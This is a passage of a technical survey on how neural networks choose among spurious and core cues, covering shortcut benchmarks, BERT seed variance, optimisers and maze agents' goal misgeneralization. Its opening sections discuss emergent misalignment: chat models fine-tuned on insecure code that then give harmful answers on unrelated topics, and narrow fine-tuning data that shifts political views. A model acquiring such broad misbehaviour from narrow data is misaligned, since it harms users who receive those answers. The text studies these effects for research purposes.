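The same ambiguity arises when developers fine-tune a chat model on a narrow task. If every example shows an assistant writing insecure code, the model could learn to write insecure code, or it could learn to act with bad intent in general. Both rules fit the examples, so developers can tell which one the model learned only from its answers to unrelated questions. Models fine-tuned on such code have given harmful answers on subjects other than programming, a result known as emergent misalignment.

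In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to steer one such fine-tuning run towards another solution. They found no strong runs that kept better general behaviour while fitting the training data equally well. They could also use the activations that evaluation questions produced before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned the model's answers would be afterwards.

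The activations predate the outcome, as a forecast requires. Turning them into a predicted score, however, presumably means fitting a formula to the answers of a model that has already undergone the fine-tuning. The method also predicts which questions will show the damage, but it doesn't address Lovering and colleagues' question of whether the model will learn the broad rule or the narrow one.

Intuition is a poor substitute for a measured score when predicting which cue a pretrained model will adopt. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two versions of a chat model, one trained to favour coastal teams and the other southern teams. The researchers chose nine political questions in advance. Both versions sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, where the original model almost always gave 9, and often rated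 their support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 0, where the original gave 5. These results don't match what one might expect, which is that the coastal model would become more liberal and the southern one more conservative.

The effect may also depend on unintended cues in the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately. The researchers later traced most of this to response length, which differed between the two kinds of training data. Once they had equalised the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

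*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes a task in which an auditor reads a fine-tuning dataset and predicts what unexpected behaviour, if any, it will instil. A grader can then compare the prediction with the trained model's answers. "None" is an acceptable prediction, which guards against auditors who always find something. But the prediction can't rest on the fine-tuning data alone, because pretraining also matters. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that, in an artificial language with aligned and misaligned sentences, fine-tuning worked better after an imbalanced pretraining curriculum than after a balanced one.

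### A measured score or a fixed order

When a pretrained model is fine-tuned on data with two known cues, a score computed from that model predicts its cue choice better than a fixed order of cue types. The core cue was grammatical in all 20 of Lovering and colleagues' pairs, so the order "surface before grammar" would give the same forecast for every pair. Yet the models needed no evidence against the spurious cue in some pairs and a great deal in others. The extractability ratio, which is computed from the pretrained model, ranked the pairs roughly correctly by the evidence needed for all four transformers. A fixed order also can't explain why RoBERTa's preference changed as its pretraining text increased.

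A finer ranking of cues might narrow the gap. A list that had capitalisation as a strong rival to grammar and sentence length as a weak one might rank many pairs correctly for one model. Neither Lovering and colleagues nor Warstadt and colleagues compared such a list with extractability on the same pairs. The list would also need revision for each model, since some cues ranked in opposite orders even between the original and the instruction-trained GPT-3.

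Unlike a list, the score requires access to the model's weights and examples in which the spurious cue appears without the core cue. A developer who has such examples can also add them to the fine-tuning data. The score is most useful before fine-tuning, when it can indicate roughly which spurious cues will take many contrary examples to overcome and which will take almost none.

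## What changes the ranking

The cue a network adopts can change with the network's depth, the number of training examples and the text used for pretraining. It can also change with the optimiser (the procedure that turns training errors into changes to the weights), the activation function in each unit, and the way developers alter the training images. Sometimes changing only the random seed changes the cue. Forecasters therefore have to specify which of these conditions they hold fixed.

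### The optimiser

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the classic optimiser, moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest on a small batch of examples. Muon is a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its V4 language model. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compared the two optimisers on images with a planted shortcut.

The gradient for one layer of weights is a matrix $G$, which we can split into independent directions and their strengths, $G=USV^\top$. The diagonal of $S$ holds the strengths. With a step size of $\eta$, and leaving out momentum, the two optimisers change the weights $W$ as follows:

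$$\text{SGD: } W\leftarrow W-\eta\,USV^\top,\qquad \text{Muon: } W\leftarrow W-\eta\,UV^\top.$$

If the gradient is ten times stronger in one direction than in another, SGD moves ten times as far in that direction, while Muon moves equally far in both.

For a two-layer linear network, the learning curves have exact formulas. Let $s_k$ be the strength of the $k$-th pattern that links inputs to outputs in the data, and $\sigma_k(t)$ the amount of it that the network has learned by time $t$, starting from a small amount $c_k$. If the starting weights are tiny and already aligned with the patterns, idealised gradient descent and a simplified Muon give

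$$\sigma_k(t)=\frac{c_k\,s_k\,e^{2s_kt}}{s_k+c_k\,(e^{2s_kt}-1)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma_k(t)=\min(t^2,s_k).$$

If two patterns have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at 0.001, gradient descent will have learned less than 1% of the weak pattern by the time it has learned half of the strong one. The simplified Muon learns both at the same rate, so it finishes the weak pattern when it has learned a quarter of the strong one.

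To test whether this carries over to cues, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits. Each training image also had one lit pixel whose position indicated the digit, so both cues predicted the label perfectly. In the conflict test, the pixel's position indicated a different digit from the one shown. With the pixel at its default intensity of 1, the network trained with SGD followed the digit's shape more often than the pixel, while the network trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. The SGD network still followed the shape more often when trained for 100 epochs instead of 10. A linear probe could read both cues from the last hidden layer of either network, so both networks represented both cues but differed in which one they used more.

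The result also depended on the pixel's intensity. For each intensity, Dragutinović and colleagues recorded the highest accuracy on digits without the pixel that a network reached during training. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, up to an intensity of at least 1, and Muon did better when it was brighter. They attribute this to SGD concentrating on the stronger cue, which is the digit when the pixel is faint and the pixel when it is bright, and to Muon learning both cues more evenly, which helps only when the pixel is the stronger cue. They found the same crossover when only 95% or 90% of the training images contained the pixel.

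The comparison of peak accuracies makes both optimisers look better than they would in practice, because a developer needs images without the shortcut to know when to stop training. For forecasting, the reversal between the final networks matters more. Linear decodability in an untrained network doesn't depend on the optimiser, so it gives the same forecast for SGD and Muon. At an intensity of 1, that forecast must be wrong for one of them. A score based on prequential coding could avoid this problem, because it uses the actual training program.

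Shah and colleagues found that changing the optimiser did not affect the choice between linear and slab cues, but their experiments predate Muon. Muon's effect on cue choice in large language models is also unclear. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues used SGD or Muon to train small transformers to continue sequences that count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The SGD network could also count in steps of −2, which it had never seen, while the Muon network was poor at this. But neither network could do it when the researchers switched to cross-entropy loss, normalised the activations or added ordinary feedforward layers, all of which are standard in language models.

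### Activation functions and the scale of the weights

Mingard and colleagues showed that random weights with a wider spread weaken the preference of tanh networks for simple functions. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, extended this to other architectures and tested whether it affects cue choice. They gave networks random weights, computed the output on a regular grid of inputs and decomposed it into waves. If $a_k$ is the size of the wave with frequency $k$, the complexity of the function is the average frequency,

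$$C=\frac{\sum_k k\,a_k}{\sum_k a_k}.$$

Networks with ReLU units had low complexity at every depth and weight scale. Complexity rose steeply with both depth and weight scale in networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian units. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number only multiplies its output by the same number, whereas a tanh unit with a large input behaves almost like a switch. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered complexity for every type of unit. Layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations, removed the effect of weight scale. Network width made no difference.

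Teney and colleagues put a band of colour next to each handwritten digit and gave each image a label between 0 and 1 that increased with both the digit and the intensity of the colour. They trained two-layer networks whose units computed $\phi(\alpha(Wx+b))$, where $\phi$ is the activation function and $\alpha$ a fixed positive number, and tested them with one cue or the other randomised. With tanh, sine and Gaussian units, networks with a small $\alpha$ relied more on colour, and accuracy on the digit peaked at an intermediate $\alpha$. Changing $\alpha$ alone could therefore shift reliance from colour, the spurious cue, towards the digit, the core cue.

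Teney and colleagues explain that the best value of $\alpha$ is the one at which the complexity the architecture favours matches the complexity of the digit rule. A separate arithmetic task supports this explanation. The label depended on the remainder when a sum of integers was divided by 10, 7 or 4, and smaller divisors made the rule alternate faster. ReLU networks generalised only on the slowest version. Some other networks could learn all three, and the best $\alpha$ was larger for the faster rules. But matching the complexity isn't enough, because some types of unit failed at every $\alpha$.

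These results also weaken the evidence we get when different architectures rank cues the same way. Modern image classifiers typically combine ReLU-like units with residual connections and normalisation, so their shared preference for colour when classifying drawings may depend on these common parts. Large transformers are less well studied. Teney and colleagues found that changing the activation function in an untrained GPT-2 changed how repetitive its output was, but they didn't test whether it changed which cues a trained model uses.

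### Altered training images

Developers routinely crop, recolour or blur training images at random, which is called augmentation. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found that augmentation affected the texture preference of ImageNet networks more than the architecture or the training task did. The table shows their results for ResNet-50 on images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. Each row adds a change to those above it. The second column gives shape answers as a share of all answers that match either cue.

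| Change to training | Shape share | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| No crops below 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Alterations applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
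| Three times as many epochs | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

Kim and colleagues point out that the shape share can rise simply because a network gets worse at recognising texture. That explains only part of the rise here. If shape answers had stayed at 11.7% while texture answers fell to 23.3%, the share would have reached only 33%. The networks also became much better at recognising shape in these images, though they lost 5.5 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs.

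Changes to the architecture had smaller effects. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith measured a shape share of 23.2% for a standard ResNet-50 and 20.2% for a version that used attention in place of convolution. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored between 14.9% and 36.7%. SimCLR, which trains a network without labels to match altered copies of the same picture, gave 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training. SimCLR's advantage probably came from the alterations, because ordinary training on pictures altered in the same way gave 40.4%.

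Distorting the colours or adding noise makes surface details less reliable as a guide to the label. A forecaster who measures texture's predictivity on the original photographs will therefore overestimate it. Forecasters should measure both predictivity and availability on the altered images the network receives.

### Colour and shape in maze agents

A large experiment on random seeds used reinforcement-learning agents instead of classifiers trained on labelled images. An agent receives a picture of its surroundings and chooses a move, and training adjusts its network so that it collects more reward. The problem is similar because several properties may identify the rewarded object.

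Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to reach a yellow line in randomly generated mazes, then replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line. Agents trained with several different seeds reliably went to the gem, so they seemed to have learned the goal's colour rather than its shape.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports a flaw in this test. The software shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 mazes, this erased the gem only 20% of the time but the red line about half the time, which left the agent no red line to head for.

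They built a simpler version in which every maze was 5 × 5 squares, the objects had pure colours and the lines stayed visible. This cut training time from about 40 GPU hours per agent to 40 GPU minutes. They trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them on over 10 million episodes, changing only the seed within each group. The seed determined both the training mazes and the initial weights, so agents in the same group didn't train on identical data.

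An agent's preference for an object is the share of 1,000 test mazes in which it reached that object before the other. Agents crossed an invisible second object by accident in about 20% of mazes, so 80% counts as a full preference. Trained agents usually needed about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for random movement.

The first 100 agents learned to find a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment, but several had no preference. When the line was green, many chose the line and others still chose the gem. A general preference for colour over shape can't explain why the line's colour mattered, because neither line was yellow.

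Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain it by the way computers store colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel alone. On a black background, this determines which test objects it can detect:

| Channel the agent uses | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem |
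|---|---|---|
| Red | Both visible | Only the gem visible |
| Green | Only the gem visible | Both visible |

Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested the explanation by training another 100 agents on black backgrounds. When these agents had to choose between a red and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Agents that favoured the green line should mostly use the green channel, and so should prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They generally did, but preference between the two lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in the choice between gem and red line ($R^2=0.56$), a weaker relationship than the researchers had expected.

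Another group of 100 agents fits the explanation less well. They learned to find a red line on a black background, where the line is visible only in the red channel. The test offered a yellow line and a red gem, both fully visible in that channel. An agent using only the red channel could tell them apart only by shape, so it should choose the line if it had learned the shape. Instead, the agents split roughly evenly between the two objects, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they can't explain why.

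They also trained 512 agents to find a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving competently, so competent agents in this group very rarely put the exact colour ahead of the shape, although most of the first 100 agents had seemed to do so. Another agent did worse than random movement when both objects were lines in single-channel colours, and two seemed to ignore the blue channel.

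With so many agents and tests, a search for outliers is bound to find some. But test noise can't account for the agent that preferred the white gem, because a share based on 1,000 mazes has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. Such agents would also be easy to miss. If one seed in 512 produces one, there is only about a 2% chance that ten new training runs will include such an agent.

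### One hundred runs of the same language model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found large differences between seeds in a supervised task as well. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

On the ordinary test, the runs were between 83.6% and 84.8% accurate, and any two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. On conflicting pairs, where the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. One run therefore followed the shared words in 95% of conflicts and another in only 45%. The spread also depended on the grammar of the sentences:

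| Source of the conflict | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object exchanged | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra noun in a prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Extra noun in a relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive verb | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Some of the variation in accuracy between runs depends on which examples happen to be in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimates how much by fine-tuning BERT 1,000 times on another language task. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of examples. For a larger version of BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation came from real differences in accuracy between the trained models.

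Independent random errors can't explain the results on conflicts. When the subject and object were swapped, the standard deviation between runs was 17 points. Random errors would produce that much variation only if the test had about five sentences, and it had far more.

McCoy and colleagues suspect that training could end at many equally attractive solutions, and that small accidents determined which one a run reached. Later work by Juneja and colleagues, summarised in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports part of this. It found that runs that did well on the shared-word conflicts and runs that failed lie in separate basins, or regions of low training error. Scimeca and colleagues also explained cue choice by basins, but in their drawings the basin for colour was so large that nearly every run ended there.

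Hermann and Lampinen's finding that easy cues lead to more consistent networks need not conflict with these results, because each of their networks had only one useful cue and so had no choice to make. They measured consistency by recording how differently a network responds to each pair of images and correlating these differences between two networks. The average correlation was 0.624 for two networks trained to recognise shape and 0.408 for two trained to recognise texture, which is harder. These correlations describe how similar networks are when they use the same cue, whereas the BERT runs differed in how far they relied on each cue. Hermann and Lampinen also fixed the initial weights across their image experiments, so the correlations may understate the effect of changing the seed.

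Both findings can therefore be true. If they are, and shared words are the easier cue, the BERT runs that rely on shared words should have more similar activations than the runs that rely on grammar. The weights of all 100 runs are public, so this is easy to check.

### Whether a wide gap makes the choice predictable

One hypothesis could account for much of this variation: the choice is predictable when one cue is much more available than the other, and close to chance when they are about equally available. The parameter-volume theory, in which each extra bit halves a rule's volume, makes this precise. If two cues are equally predictive and one rule is $b$ bits shorter, a run adopts the shorter rule with probability

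$$P=\frac{1}{1+2^{-b}}.$$

This is 50% when the rules are equally long, 89% for a difference of three bits and 99.9% for ten.

The best support comes from artificial data, where researchers know how the cues compare. Networks consistently chose a linear cue over slab cues and, in drawings, colour over shape. When all the cues had five slabs, different runs adopted different cues. The maze agents trained on a yellow line also faced a near-tie, since the line was equally bright in the red and green channels. When tested with a red line and a green line, they split about evenly between the two.

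The BERT runs also fit the hypothesis, but they don't test it. Almost every run followed the shared words when the conflict came from a passive verb, while the runs varied widely on the other constructions. We would expect this if passives are much harder for BERT to use. But nobody measured the availability of each construction separately, and inferring it from the spread would be circular. Averages near 0% also leave little room for variation. Computing Lovering and colleagues' extractability score for each construction before fine-tuning would provide an independent measure.

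Other results contradict the second half of the hypothesis, because networks often use both cues when the two are nearly equal. Many maze agents had no strong preference between red and green, and even the best BERT runs followed the shared words in a substantial share of conflicts. On the photographs of faces, no cue dominated, yet three architectures ranked ethnicity, gender and age in the same order. A forecaster could have predicted moderate reliance on all three cues with some confidence, so a small gap between cues doesn't have to make behaviour random.

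Rare outliers are compatible with the hypothesis, since a gap of nine bits would still produce one exception in 513 runs. The even split among agents trained on a red line is harder to interpret, because nobody knows how available its colour and shape were. The gap also has to be measured with the same optimiser, since the two cues ranked in opposite orders under SGD and Muon.

None of these studies of seeds changed the gap in small steps and recorded how the runs divided at each one. The simplified maze would suit such an experiment. Researchers could dim the green channel of the yellow line and train 100 agents at each of ten brightness levels, which would take about 670 GPU hours. If the hypothesis is right, the share of agents that rely on the green channel should fall smoothly as it dims.

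## Whether a ranking can shorten the list of cues to test

If networks reliably adopt the most available of several predictive cues, an evaluator could score a list of candidate proxies, test the few at the top and skip the rest. This works only under four conditions:

1. The cue that the network adopted is on the list.
2. Scoring a cue costs less than the conflict test it would replace.
3. The adopted cue usually comes near the top.
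4. The order holds for the system under test, with its own architecture, training data and optimiser.

Suppose an evaluator lists 30 candidate cues, and the list has a 0.7 chance of including the cue the network adopts. If it does, that cue has a 0.8 chance of ranking in the top three. Assuming that a conflict test never misses, testing the top three finds the adopted cue with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Testing all 30 raises the probability to only 0.7, because the adopted cue may not be on the list.

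Without a ranking, the evaluator would need 24 randomly chosen tests to catch the cue with probability 0.56. The ranking therefore saves 21 tests, and it is worth having if scoring all 30 cues takes less work than running those 21 tests, or less than 0.7 of a test per cue. Improving the list can help more than further testing. If a better search for candidates raised the probability that the list contains the cue from 0.7 to 0.9, and the ranking stayed as good, three tests would catch the cue with probability 0.72, compared with 0.7 for testing all 30 cues on the original list.

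### The case for testing fewer cues

Where cues differ greatly in availability, networks adopt the same one so consistently that a single test might be enough. In the slab experiments, networks followed one linear cue over 249 others. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) found similar consistency with images made of four blocks: a handwritten digit, a photographed house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. Each block predicted the training label. They trained 32 networks with different seeds and repeated the experiment five times. Every network followed the digit and did no better than chance when only one of the other blocks was informative.

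An evaluator could have predicted this from the network's accuracy on each block alone. When Teney and colleagues trained the same kind of network with only one informative block, it reached 99.7% accuracy on the digit, 89.7% on the house number, 77.4% on the clothing and 68.7% on the photograph. Ranking the blocks by these figures and testing only the first would have revealed the adopted cue in all 160 networks.

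Scores have also predicted more than which cue wins. Marty and colleagues used description length to predict switching points, and their predictions correlated strongly with the observed points. Extractability roughly ordered pairs of cues in four pretrained language models.

A ranking can be fairly crude for this purpose. Scimeca and colleagues' basin estimates put size and shape in the wrong order, but that mistake doesn't matter if the evaluator tests both. An evaluator can also use the ranking only to order the tests, and keep testing until the budget runs out. Apart from the extra work of scoring the cues, this is no worse than testing in random order unless the ranking is worse than chance.

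### Short lists and expensive scores

The evidence for rankings comes from very short lists. Hermann and colleagues compared two hidden cues, Marty and colleagues used a digit, a colour and a watermark, and the extractability studies used pairs. The researchers also chose the cues, often so that one was clearly easier than the other. A hospital's list of 30 candidate proxies would probably contain many that are about equally available.

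A score that does well on pairs of cues may do badly on a long list. Suppose it ranks the adopted cue above any given rival 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. With 29 rivals, an average of 2.9 will rank above the adopted cue, which will then reach the top three only 43% of the time. To match the 80% in the invented example, the score would have to be right on about 95% of pairs. Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, so these figures are only a guide, but they show how much harder the third condition is to meet with thirty candidates than with two.

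Several scores also save little effort, because the evaluator must isolate the cue before computing them, and that is most of the work of testing it.

| Method | Examples needed for each cue | Training needed for each cue |
|---|---|---|
| Share of image variance | Training images labelled by cue | None |
| Kernel availability | Training images labelled by cue | None |
| Linear decodability | Labelled images in which the cues vary independently | One linear classifier |
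| Extractability | Examples with the spurious cue but not the core cue | Repeated fine-tuning |
| Description length | Images with every other cue shuffled | A series of networks from scratch |
| Conflict test | Images in which the cues disagree | None |

An evaluator who has the examples needed to measure a cue's linear decodability, extractability or description length can usually run a conflict test with the same examples. These scores are therefore mainly useful before there is a finished system to test.

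Kernel availability and the share of variance need only labels, but both have failed to predict a network's final preference. The share of variance failed on Colored-MNIST, and kernel availability failed on the version of Waterbirds with smaller birds.

### When suppressing one shortcut exposes another

A correct ranking can become wrong as soon as developers act on it. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* with UrbanCars, a dataset of pictures that each show a car on a background with another object beside it. The network has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background (such as an alley or a forest road) and the other object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) each match the label in 95% of the images, independently of each other. Both therefore match the label in 90.25% of the images, and neither does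 in 0.25%.

A ResNet-50 with ordinary training was 97.6% accurate on this mixture. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was misleading, by 11.2 points when only the object was misleading, and by 69.2 points when both were. Testing the shortcuts one at a time would have greatly understated how much the network depended on the two together. With 30 candidates, an evaluator might have to test 435 pairs.

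Li and colleagues then tried methods that use labels for a shortcut to suppress it. Group DRO gives more weight to the groups of images with the highest error, DI trains a separate output layer for each value of the shortcut, and SUBG discards images until all groups are the same size. The table gives the fall in accuracy in points, so a negative number is a rise.

| Labels used | Method | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
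|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background | Group DRO | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Background | DI | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 |
| Background | SUBG | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Object | Group DRO | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Object | DI | 36.1 | −2.8 | 35.8 |
| Object | SUBG | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Both | DI | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

Every method that suppressed only one shortcut made the network more vulnerable to the other. Under ordinary training, the background did more damage than the object, but this order reversed when the methods had background labels. Retraining only the last layer with background labels had a smaller effect but also reversed the order, with falls of 9.8 points for the background and 13.6 for the object.

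Li and colleagues describe this as amplified reliance on the other shortcut, but part of the effect may come from losing a helpful cue. When only the object is misleading, the background still indicates the right label. A network that stops using the background loses that help, even if it relies on the object no more than before.

Their figures allow a rough check. In the ordinary network, a misleading object lowers accuracy by about 13 percentage points when the background is right and 54 when it is wrong, an average of 33. After DI with background labels, the drop is about 28 points with either background, so average reliance on the object fell slightly. With the same labels, the average drop rose to about 38 points after SUBG and 40 after group DRO. The clearest increase came from SUBG with object labels, which raised the average drop caused by a misleading background from 37 points to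 64. SUBG keeps about a tenth of the UrbanCars training images. According to the compression theory, a smaller training set favours simpler cues, which may explain why SUBG's effect was so large.

Other methods don't need shortcut labels, because they guess the shortcut from what a network learns early in training. After one pass through the UrbanCars data, the ordinary network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of the held-out validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were between 71% and 72%. Which shortcut the methods suppressed depended on whether they guessed after one pass or two. When one of them, EIIL, guessed after one pass, the remaining accuracy drop was 4.2 points for the background and 24.7 for the object. When it guessed after two, the drops were 21.5 and 6.8.

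Even a routine change to training can reorder the shortcuts. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, increased the accuracy drop caused by a misleading background from 15.3 to 45.0 percentage points and reduced the drop caused by a misleading object to 4.8.

### The watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also describe a shortcut in ImageNet that few evaluators would have thought to list. Many training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, naming a carton factory or a contact there. None of the carton images in the validation set has one. To test whether networks relied on the watermark, Li and colleagues overlaid every validation image with a transparent one showing the Chinese word for "shortcut". Because this wording differed from the original, a network that responded to it was responding to the presence of a watermark.

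An ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on carton images was 40 percentage points higher when they had the watermark. The average gain across a wide range of networks was 26.7 points. Versions of CLIP gained 12 to 16 points without any training on ImageNet, perhaps because the watermark also appears in carton images in LAION, a collection of web images used to train some of these versions.

Across all 1,000 classes, the watermark lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. The learned link with cartons probably accounts for only part of this drop, because the network's average probability for "carton" rose by less than 8 percentage points. A watermark across the middle of a picture also partly obscures the object.

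Li and colleagues report the same trade-off on ImageNet as on UrbanCars, but the evidence is much weaker. When they retrained ResNet-50's last layer with photographs restyled to weaken texture, the gain on watermarked cartons rose from 30 to 36 points. Changing the backgrounds instead gave the same rise. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so a 6-point rise amounts to three images. Training against the watermark lowered the carton gain to 14 points. It also increased the fall on a test of background reliance from 5.19 to 5.34 points, but that difference could easily be chance.

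The UrbanCars results show that an evaluator has to recompute the ranking after each intervention, rather than remove the cue that developers have suppressed and keep the others in their old order. A score computed on the new training data could predict the reversal in UrbanCars, because balancing the images by background lowers the background's predictivity from 95% to 50% and leaves the object's at 95%. But every round of changes requires another full set of scores, and possibly tests of pairs.

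Li and colleagues propose a method that suppresses several shortcuts at once. It trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image, and a classifier that sets how much weight each layer gets. On UrbanCars, this reduced the three falls in accuracy to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. But developers have to know every kind of shortcut in advance, so the method can't make up for an incomplete list.

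### Training classifiers that use different cues

One way to extend the list is to train many classifiers that all fit the training data but respond to different parts of the input. Teney and colleagues do this by adding a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\sum_i R(g_i)+\lambda\sum_{i\neq j}\sum_k \nabla g_i(h_k)\cdot\nabla g_j(h_k).$$

Here $R(g_i)$ is the training error of classifier $g_i$, and $h_k$ is the $k$-th training example, either raw or processed by a network that all the classifiers share. The gradient $\nabla g_i(h_k)$ measures how the classifier's top score changes with each part of $h_k$. The penalty is large when two classifiers respond to the same parts in the same way, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

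The table shows the results for images with four blocks. Each figure is the percentage accuracy of the best network in the group on test images in which only that block was informative.

| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 networks, different seeds | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| 32 networks with the penalty | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 96 networks with the penalty | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |
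| Only that block informative in training | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

Changing the seed uncovered only one of the four cues that the penalty uncovered. Spectral decoupling, a different penalty that discourages large outputs, left the networks at chance on every cue except the digit.

The method is not guaranteed to find every cue. Teney and colleagues warn that using too few classifiers may leave several cues mixed together in one, while using too many may split a single cue between them. The evaluator also has to work out which cue each classifier uses. This is easy when the classifier's gradients highlight one block of a collage, but harder in an ordinary photograph, where the same region contains colour, texture and outline. The classifiers show only which cues could fit the training data, so the evaluator still has to test which of those cues the real system adopted.

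Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use a second set of images, without labels, from the setting in which the system will work. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, called heads. Every head has to fit the labelled training data, while on the unlabelled images a penalty makes the heads' answers as independent of each other as possible. For heads $i$ and $j$, the penalty is the mutual information between their answers,

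$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big),$$

which is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. Simply rewarding disagreement wouldn't work, because a head that always gave the opposite answer would disagree everywhere while using the same cue.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in every training image. The better of its two heads reached 82.4% on the worst group of test images, compared with 34.8% for two ordinary networks. Their implementation of the gradient penalty reached 33.4%, but they used only two models, whereas Teney and colleagues trained at least eight. On MNIST-CIFAR, where the digit and photograph matched perfectly, DivDis scored over 75% and ordinary training about 50%.

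Lee and colleagues choose between the heads by requesting labels for the images where the heads disagree most. On MNIST-CIFAR, one label was enough. These images would also help an evaluator name the cues, because they form a conflict test that nobody had to design. With a bird classifier, for example, they might be mostly waterbirds on land.

DivDis can separate cues only if they point to different labels in some of the unlabelled images. Benoit, Jiang and Atanov (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that methods like DivDis are highly sensitive to the mix of unlabelled images, and that the best architecture and pretraining depend on that mix. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a version that doesn't need a separate unlabelled set.

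### Searching for groups of errors

Other methods look for error slices, which are groups of misclassified inputs that share a trait, and then try to name the trait. If a bird classifier often fails on landbirds near water, for example, the trait "near water" suggests that the classifier uses the background as a cue.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, apply this idea to networks that first predict named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predict the label from the concepts alone. Their method has three steps:

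1. For each concept, change the network's prediction and measure how much the label probabilities move. Keep the concepts with the largest effect.
2. Group the misclassified images by their predictions for those concepts.
3. Describe each group by the concepts that most affect which images belong to it.

They tested the method on datasets with known error groups. For each known group, they took the best-matching discovered group and counted how many of its ten most typical images belonged to the known group. The average share was 0.78 or 0.83 on Waterbirds, depending on how they trained the network, and at least 0.95 on a task of adding two handwritten digits. An earlier method, Domino, works on ordinary networks, where it scored between 0.44 and 0.75 on four datasets.

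Konforti and colleagues' method also found a cue that wasn't deliberately planted in Waterbirds, the bird's size. About 94% of the birds labeled "medium size" are waterbirds, and in one group of errors the network wrongly predicted "medium size" for landbirds and so classified them as waterbirds. A list that contained only the background would have missed this. But the network could use size only because size was among its concepts. The method needs complete concept labels, including 112 for the parts of the birds, so researchers still have to list the cues in advance.

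*UNBOX* (2026) needs less access to the system, using only its output probabilities and a starting phrase such as "a picture of a bird". On Waterbirds, it produced "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) reports many concepts that competing methods had missed, but no spurious concept for the blonde-hair class in CelebA, where most of the faces are women's.

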